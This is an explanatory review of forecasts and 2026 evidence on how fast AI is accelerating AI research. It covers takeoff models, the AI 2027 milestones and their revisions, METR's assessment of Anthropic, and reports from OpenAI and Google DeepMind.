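The first commenter also proposed a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips but is staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of whom are only as able as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of speed and ability stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson thought this was probably the best argument against the frontier-experiments version. A defender could answer that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more.

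The time each experiment takes also limits progress, however many chips a company has. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, a company can complete only 52 in a year. Davidson thinks researchers could shorten and improve experiments enough to keep this limit from holding progress below ten times today's pace, but he expects it to slow them somewhat.

### Research tasks that AI can't do

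Human labor could also be a bottleneck. In the October 2026 paper, Tadepalli leaves compute for experiments out of the model and examines what happens while people still have to do part of the research. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it can already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

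Neither can sustain an explosion by itself. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. When AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research effort can rise by at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human-only level when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times at 90% and 130,000 times at 99%. (Davidson's 2023 forecast used an elasticity of two-thirds, which turns the exponent into 3. This is why his upper bound was a cube.)

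If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Chips that can run enough AI to do the work of 1,000 people can't add more than that, even if AI can do every task. In the long run, the overall rate of progress therefore depends on whichever of the two improves more slowly.

Tadepalli gives efficiency and capability each their own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for a software explosion. The value for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The value for capability is 3.45, based on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of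 the work that still needs people.

The 60% figure is an ambitious extrapolation. It assumes that AI research consists of tasks whose lengths follow the same pattern as METR's tests. It also depends on 15 test tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. But capability has a wide margin, so even a large error might not change the result.

The value for efficiency is barely above the threshold of 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of draws, and both values exceeded 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

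Leaving out experiments makes these results too favourable to an explosion. If we count experiment compute as a research input, using Tadepalli's alternative figure, total inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the value for efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.80. On the other hand, in the model, AI never automates research completely, and superhuman judgement about what to research counts as just another efficiency gain. Some forecasters expect those two developments to drive takeoff.

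### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

In a paper first released in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that r is about 1, since both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

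They estimate the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

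The gain per point could have risen recently without showing in that average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%. But if research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15%, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that the loop is within about a factor of two of the threshold than that the loop is below it.

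Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the compute. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as when it makes existing software run faster, and least with new model designs.

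### The experiment that could settle it

The best way to measure the elasticity would be a randomised trial inside a leading AI company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. The company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

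The survey would show which input managers value more, but it couldn't settle whether limited computing power puts a ceiling on research speed. If labour and computing power have equal weights, doubling labour speeds up research by 38% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager could detect differences that small. With a hundred times the labour, the gains are about 4-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold, which even a rough trial could distinguish. A company couldn't add that many people to a team, but it could run the trial with AI agents, provided that they can do most of the research themselves.

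Such a trial would show how far labour can replace compute at today's model sizes, but not whether useful experiments have to grow as models do. Ho and Whitfill propose investigating that by testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If AI researchers could reliably identify the best ideas using small runs, they could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. The decisive comparison requires a training run at frontier scale, so only a handful of companies could carry it out.

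## A forecast by milestones: AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of a fictional company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by December 2027. They later stressed that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, worked out the numbers for the last stretch of the story. Instead of tracking effective compute, they set out four milestones:

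- A **superhuman coder** does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder but 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** does the same for all of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further above the company's best researcher than that person is above the median one. The gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale.
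- A **superintelligence** is that far above the best human professional at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing then. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) examined the arrival date separately. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, and how much faster AI makes software research at the start and end of the step.

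| Milestone | Median date | Date in the story | Speed-up of software research | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 |
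| Superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

More than a century of human research therefore takes about 13 months. The 80% range for the final date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. AGI is not one of the milestones, but it would presumably arrive between the second and the fourth, so the implied time from AGI to superintelligence is shorter than 13 months.

### One step in full

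Take the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. Humans would need 19 years. With a constant 25-fold speed-up the work would take nine months, and with a constant 250-fold speed-up it would take four weeks. The forecast has the speed-up grow exponentially from the first figure to the second. If it grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of work completed, then

calendar years = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

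where H is the number of human-only years, m₁ and m₂ are the speed-ups at the start and end, and ln is the natural logarithm. Here that gives

19 × (0.04 − 0.004) ÷ 2.30 = 0.30 years

or about three and a half months, which matches the median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The first half of the work takes nearly three months and the second half less than one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the 19 years from a few guesses. They suppose that when AI matches the company's median researcher, people have done about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. Another 5 years' worth would bring AI level with the best researcher, increasing the total by half, to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice more, to about 34, which would take humans 19 years. If the first gap took 10 years instead of 5, the total would have to double twice to close the next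 one, from 20 to 80, and humans would need 60 years.

| Assumption changed | Time for this step |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months |
| Humans need 60 years | 11 months |
| Humans need 2.3 years (low end of the 80% range) | 13 days |
| Humans need 380 years (high end) | 6 years |
| Speed-up rises from 8 to 80 | 11 months |
| Speed-up rises from 139 to 1,390 | 20 days |

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, put this step at about a year.

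### Speed-ups from small surveys

Critics most often complain that the forecast's speed-ups are guesses. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. Experiments would still take time to run, but researchers could give all their chips to the most urgent project, try ideas at a smaller scale and catch bugs before they ruin a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for these gains to get a speed-up of 5.8 times, which they rounded down to 5.

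Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying separate gains again gave 417, which they set aside mainly because it felt too high. The second method starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would slow them to 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. (Their formula gives 26%, which makes little difference.) Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied that by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved it because copies share blind spots, which gave 26.

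The third method gave 24. It takes the tenfold speed-up implied by the survey of five researchers that Davidson and Houlden used, and again multiplies by 2.5. The agreement between 24 and 26 is less reassuring than it looks because both methods depend on the 2.5. That figure comes from asking eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher.

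The higher speed-ups are extrapolated from estimates by the same eight people. They thought that a company whose staff all chose experiments as well as its best researcher would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff were all average. Two more jumps of that size multiply the speed-up by roughly ten, which gives the figure of 250.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the forecast relies heavily on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to do without it. That is fair, but their simulation includes no uncertainty about the speed-ups, so the real range of outcomes is even wider than the enormous one they published.

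### Does one milestone lead to the next?

Forecasting by milestones also assumes that they come in a set order. The first part of that order is a safe assumption, because a full AI researcher has to be able to code, and the 15% chance of zero years between those two milestones covers the case in which the first superhuman coder can already do everything else a researcher does. The last step is harder to defend. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect skill at AI research to carry over to other fields, so they allow only about half as much time for mastering every other cognitive task as for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute this assumption, because of the data that other fields require. Tadepalli finds their objection plausible but doesn't take a side.

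Even within AI research, some skills may improve more slowly than others. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) alters the AI Futures Project's later model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether a better test score means a better product, which is hard to check automatically. AI overtakes top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027 if that skill improves as fast as the others, but not until February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of the speed. One slow skill could therefore delay that milestone by 20 months, though the slower rate is an assumption.

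Some critics argue more generally that if a task AI can't speed up takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't become more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better judgement can reduce how much of the task is necessary. A researcher who picks experiments that are five times as informative needs fewer of them, even if each takes as long as before. Research could then speed up more than tenfold, but the forecast comes to depend on how far judgement can improve beyond that of the best humans, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess is at least a thousandfold.

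The forecast's other weak point is its treatment of compute. It holds training compute fixed, which makes it cautious, but it accounts for the shortage of chips for experiments only through the polls. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that once experiments and data are counted, returns to research effort (r) are probably near or below 1, and that software efficiency would rise less than tenfold before progress slowed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r is 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but Kokotajlo and Lifland count doublings of research speed, not efficiency.

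They defend the high value by arguing that efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. Researchers usually measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old one's performance. But the old algorithm might not match the new one with any amount of compute, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a good reason to think the usual estimates are too low, but it doesn't support 4 in particular. That value follows from the guess that humans need 5 years to get from the median researcher to the best. If they need 10, r falls to about 2.3.

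Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a simpler reply in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten). He argues that faster thinking must help somewhat even with fixed compute, and that these small gains compound into a takeoff of about a year. But the gains compound only if none of them makes the shortage of experiments much worse, which is the point in dispute.

### The model of December 2025

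The AI Futures Project replaced both of its forecasts in December 2025. Its new model lets compute grow and centres on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before in the old forecast, but would take 20% more in the new model's median case if taste were the only thing improving. The median takeoff is therefore longer, although the model still gives a 38% chance of one as fast as the old median. Growing compute also keeps progress going in many of the slowest cases, where software progress alone would have petered out.

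After adjusting for what the model omits, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that full automation of coding would lead to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three.

The starting date moved much further. With median settings, one version of the old timelines model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from correcting how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The old model contained a bug. It also ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research effort would double the pace of software progress forever. Another year came from including the compute that experiments need. These mistakes affected the starting date but not the time between milestones.

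By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "Automated Coder", an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what result on METR's time-horizon tests would correspond to full automation.

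Between those updates, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a companion to its policy scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that going from the Automated Coder to "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" takes 1.5 years at full speed. Others now quote this figure as the group's forecast, but it comes from a passage on how risk assessors might work, not from the group's model. Top-Expert-Dominating AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it a strict version of AGI. Most of the 1.5 years therefore falls before the period between AGI and superintelligence.

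In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats it as the group's estimate and builds an economic model on it. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples every year, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. The first half of the climb in capability then takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, so a slowdown that began at the halfway point could lengthen only those last three months.

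### How 2026 compared, and the November update

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that rate, they calculated, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With data up to July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%. By the same calculation, takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

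The comparison reversed in November, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

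The 1.7 isn't directly comparable with the speed-ups in the original forecast, which apply only to software. If software accounts for half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, the equivalent software speed-up is about 2.4, or roughly half what they expected from a superhuman coder.

The first comparison averages many predictions, while the second covers only how much AI speeds up research. If both are right, AI has been less capable than AI 2027 predicted, but more useful to AI researchers than predicted for a given level of capability.

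Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Since the 2025 forecast they have lowered the bar for a superhuman AI researcher, which no longer needs to be 30 times as fast as the best human or 30 times as numerous. Their methods give these dates for it:

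| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

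The last method is the least trustworthy. When a model gives a very low probability to what happens, the few runs that match the outcome may do so by luck, and the model itself may be wrong. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May 2026, makes the predicted date later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations don't have this problem, but they all start from a few months of data, much of it from one company.

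Others changed their forecasts less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli expects that extra compute for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labour does. If so, the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

Earlier dates also don't imply a shorter takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest limits on the speed-up that some economists proposed. Davidson always thought a somewhat higher limit was more plausible, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test for one.

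## How much AI already speeds up AI research: evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Forecasts of takeoff rely on guesses about how much AI will speed up AI research. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how much it already does, and METR examined Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason.

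### What METR measured

METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free AI tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

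The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on its team agreed on 2.

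Data on unreleased models make a real acceleration more likely. METR added models that Anthropic had used internally but never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. These models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and they fit a lasting change of pace better than a single jump. The released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that such a jump could have occurred because Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model and may have used an unusual amount of computing power, in which case progress might soon have slowed again. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

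The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation METR offers for the difference is that Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is too low. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a time before late 2025, so "twice as fast" may partly reflect a low starting point.

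All these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR says it is uncertain how performance on such tasks relates to broader abilities, and Anthropic's models now score close to full marks on many of the tests.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster.

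That reason is plausible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate. The benchmark evidence they can see is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so anyone who accepts 2 is largely trusting METR. That trust has some basis, because METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

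METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows that what a company leaves out of a public report can matter a lot. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version Anthropic released in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double, while the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

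### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's own staff don't agree on the share. METR thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, an 80% share means AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

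The most specific challenge to the 80% figure comes from Tadepalli (2026). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more chips. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. Another said they were no longer limited by coding, only by ideas and compute.

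Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by the same factor as the company multiplies its research compute, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in those proportions gives 44% of the acceleration from AI labour and 36% from extra research compute, with the other 20% unexplained.

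The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could get more research compute at a constant cost. It has to buy or rent more chips, or take them from customers and training runs, so each extra chip may cost more than the last. If so, the company would add fewer chips, and AI labour's share of the credit would be larger. But by Tadepalli's calculation, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for that share to reach 80%.

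The two estimates may also measure different things. If Anthropic moved chips to research only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor a reason to move the chips, so it would be fair to credit AI with the whole 80%. Tadepalli's division is more useful to anyone who wants to slow the process down, because it implies that limiting research compute would remove much of the gain.

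### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in three steps that the increase is about tenfold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

She starts from the fact that better software is only one source of progress. Training compute is the other, and it is growing at its old rate. Suppose software normally accounts for a share *s* of progress. For the total to double while compute contributes the same as before, software progress has to become

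1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 3 times if software normally accounts for half of progress, and 2.5 times if it accounts for two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next she accounts for experiments, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that each can partly replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. If compute is harder to replace, with an elasticity of 0.7, the same speedup takes 5 to 26 times the labour.

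Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic could once keep up a steady pace by hiring people and adding chips at a steady rate. Sustaining a doubled pace for several months requires ever more help from AI. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, though she stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

This last step can change the answer more than the other two. Suppose that software efficiency would ordinarily triple in a year, that it has grown faster for six months, and that only AI labour makes up the difference. The required labour speed-up then depends on returns to research effort (r):

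| Speed of software progress | Labour speed-up at the start | After six months, if r is 2 | After six months, if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 14 times | 32 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 81 times |

Ten is towards the low end of these results, so on Cotra's assumptions AI would have to be helping Anthropic's researchers enormously. It seems more likely that one of the assumptions is wrong, most likely the one Tadepalli disputes, that experiment compute has grown only at its old rate. If compute has instead grown in step with labour, a speed-up of 2 to 3 in both would have been enough at the start, rather than 4 to 9 in labour alone.

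Kwa (2026), also of METR, guesses that researchers need to be only about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. By Greenblatt's formula, 3.5 times the labour doubles software progress if research compute follows its previous trend. Overall progress would double only if something else also sped it up, such as more chips for experiments.

Cotra finds support for her figure in informal Slack polls. Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji reactions, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Even accurate answers would measure something different from what Cotra calculates. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast doesn't get through meetings any faster, but by a tenfold speed-up Cotra means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and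 talking to colleagues.

### Would the acceleration lead to superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that better AI will speed researchers up more and more, and that if this compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't get that far on its own. Davidson and Houlden's work for Forethought suggested that a developer with fully automated AI research might need about six more years' worth of progress at the old pace to reach something that would plausibly be superintelligence. How much fits into the next year depends on how the pace changes:

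| Pace of progress over the next year | Progress made, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2 times the old pace | 2 |
| Rises steadily from 2 to 4 times | 2.9 |
| Rises steadily from 2 to 13 times | 6 |

So the pace would have to rise from 2 to about 13 times the old one within twelve months. Even that may not be enough, because Anthropic would first have to finish automating its research. By Cotra's first two steps, a pace of 13 requires a labour speed-up of roughly 360 to 625, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Millions of automated researchers might provide that speed-up, but no amount of labour could raise the pace to 13 if chips for experiments were as scarce as an elasticity of 0.7 implies.

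We can't tell from METR's data whether the pace is on such a path. The 1.9 figure compares the average rate of improvement after October 2025 with the average rate before it, so a single jump to a faster, steady rate would produce the same figure as a rate that is still rising. The two would be hard to tell apart with a year of data and a confidence interval that nearly reaches 3.

The strongest evidence for compounding is that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also stresses this finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Even without bottlenecks, the pace could keep rising only if returns to research effort were high enough.

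Cunningham and colleagues calculate that Claude Opus 4.8 would have had to raise productivity about tenfold for the feedback loop to speed up without more people or chips. Anthropic's staff had stronger models by October, and the required gain doubles with every further 4.5 points on the capabilities index. Cotra's tenfold labour speed-up would therefore leave the loop close to the threshold or somewhat below it. Progress could still accelerate for a while because chips and staff are growing, but a thirteenfold pace within a year would need much stronger feedback.

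Even so, the measured acceleration was larger than many researchers expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Superintelligence within a year is possible on this evidence, but it would require another sharp rise in the pace of AI research, which nobody has yet observed.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures mostly measure the output of its staff and models. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its products and research systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI agents could write much of it. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

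Researchers disagree about how much the extra code is worth. In 2025, Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value. For example, a programmer might now build a chart-viewing tool to use for a single afternoon, which nobody would have bothered to do before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

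Kwa is more optimistic because he assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. All the standard economic models he tried then imply that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. For example, if coding and the rest of research matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, writing eight times as much code while the rest stays the same multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If the extra code is on average only a quarter as useful as the old code, the amount of useful code rises by a factor of 2.75 and output by about 1.7. So the dispute is mainly about the average value of a line, which Anthropic hasn't published.

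Surveys of how much AI helps people have a similar problem. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, but they thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Part of the difference is that people do extra tasks because AI has made them easy. When asked the same question about each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR suspects that these answers may be too high. Earlier in 2026, METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

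Even honest answers depend on how the question is worded. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, interpreted strictly, this means the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

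One of Anthropic's measurements doesn't rely on self-reports. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is impressive progress on a task that a computer can check automatically. But it doesn't mean Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast, because engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code they use every day.

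### OpenAI's tasks and Google DeepMind's trend

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

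Those rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If they learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, the success rate rises without any improvement in the agents. The success rate understates improvement if researchers give better agents harder work. A failed task can also waste time, since someone has to notice the failure and redo the work.

The same month, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

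Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind went further a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (described in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

### How the three accounts could all be true

AI can do a lot of the work at Google DeepMind without speeding up progress. Suppose the company needs three times last year's research effort to maintain its pace, because ideas are getting harder to find, but new staff and chips only double that effort. AI would then have to raise the total by another 50% to keep the capability index on its previous trend. In that case, Kavukcuoglu could fairly call AI a major factor in the year's gains even though his company's own report finds no speed-up. A company can also release models more often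 without improving them faster, if each release is a smaller improvement.

Anthropic could have pulled ahead of the trend because it started from a slow period, gave more chips to research or used AI better. If the estimate based on all developers' models is right, Anthropic's acceleration is only 1.4, much closer to what Google DeepMind reports.

The shares of work that AI does alone are compatible with this too. Anthropic puts its share at 26% of research work, with only high-level supervision from people. If AI's share *x* takes up no human time and people do the rest as slowly as before, output rises by Davidson's minimum factor of 1/(1 − *x*):

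| Developer | Work that AI does without close human help | Speed-up if people did the rest at their old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% of research work | 1.35 times |
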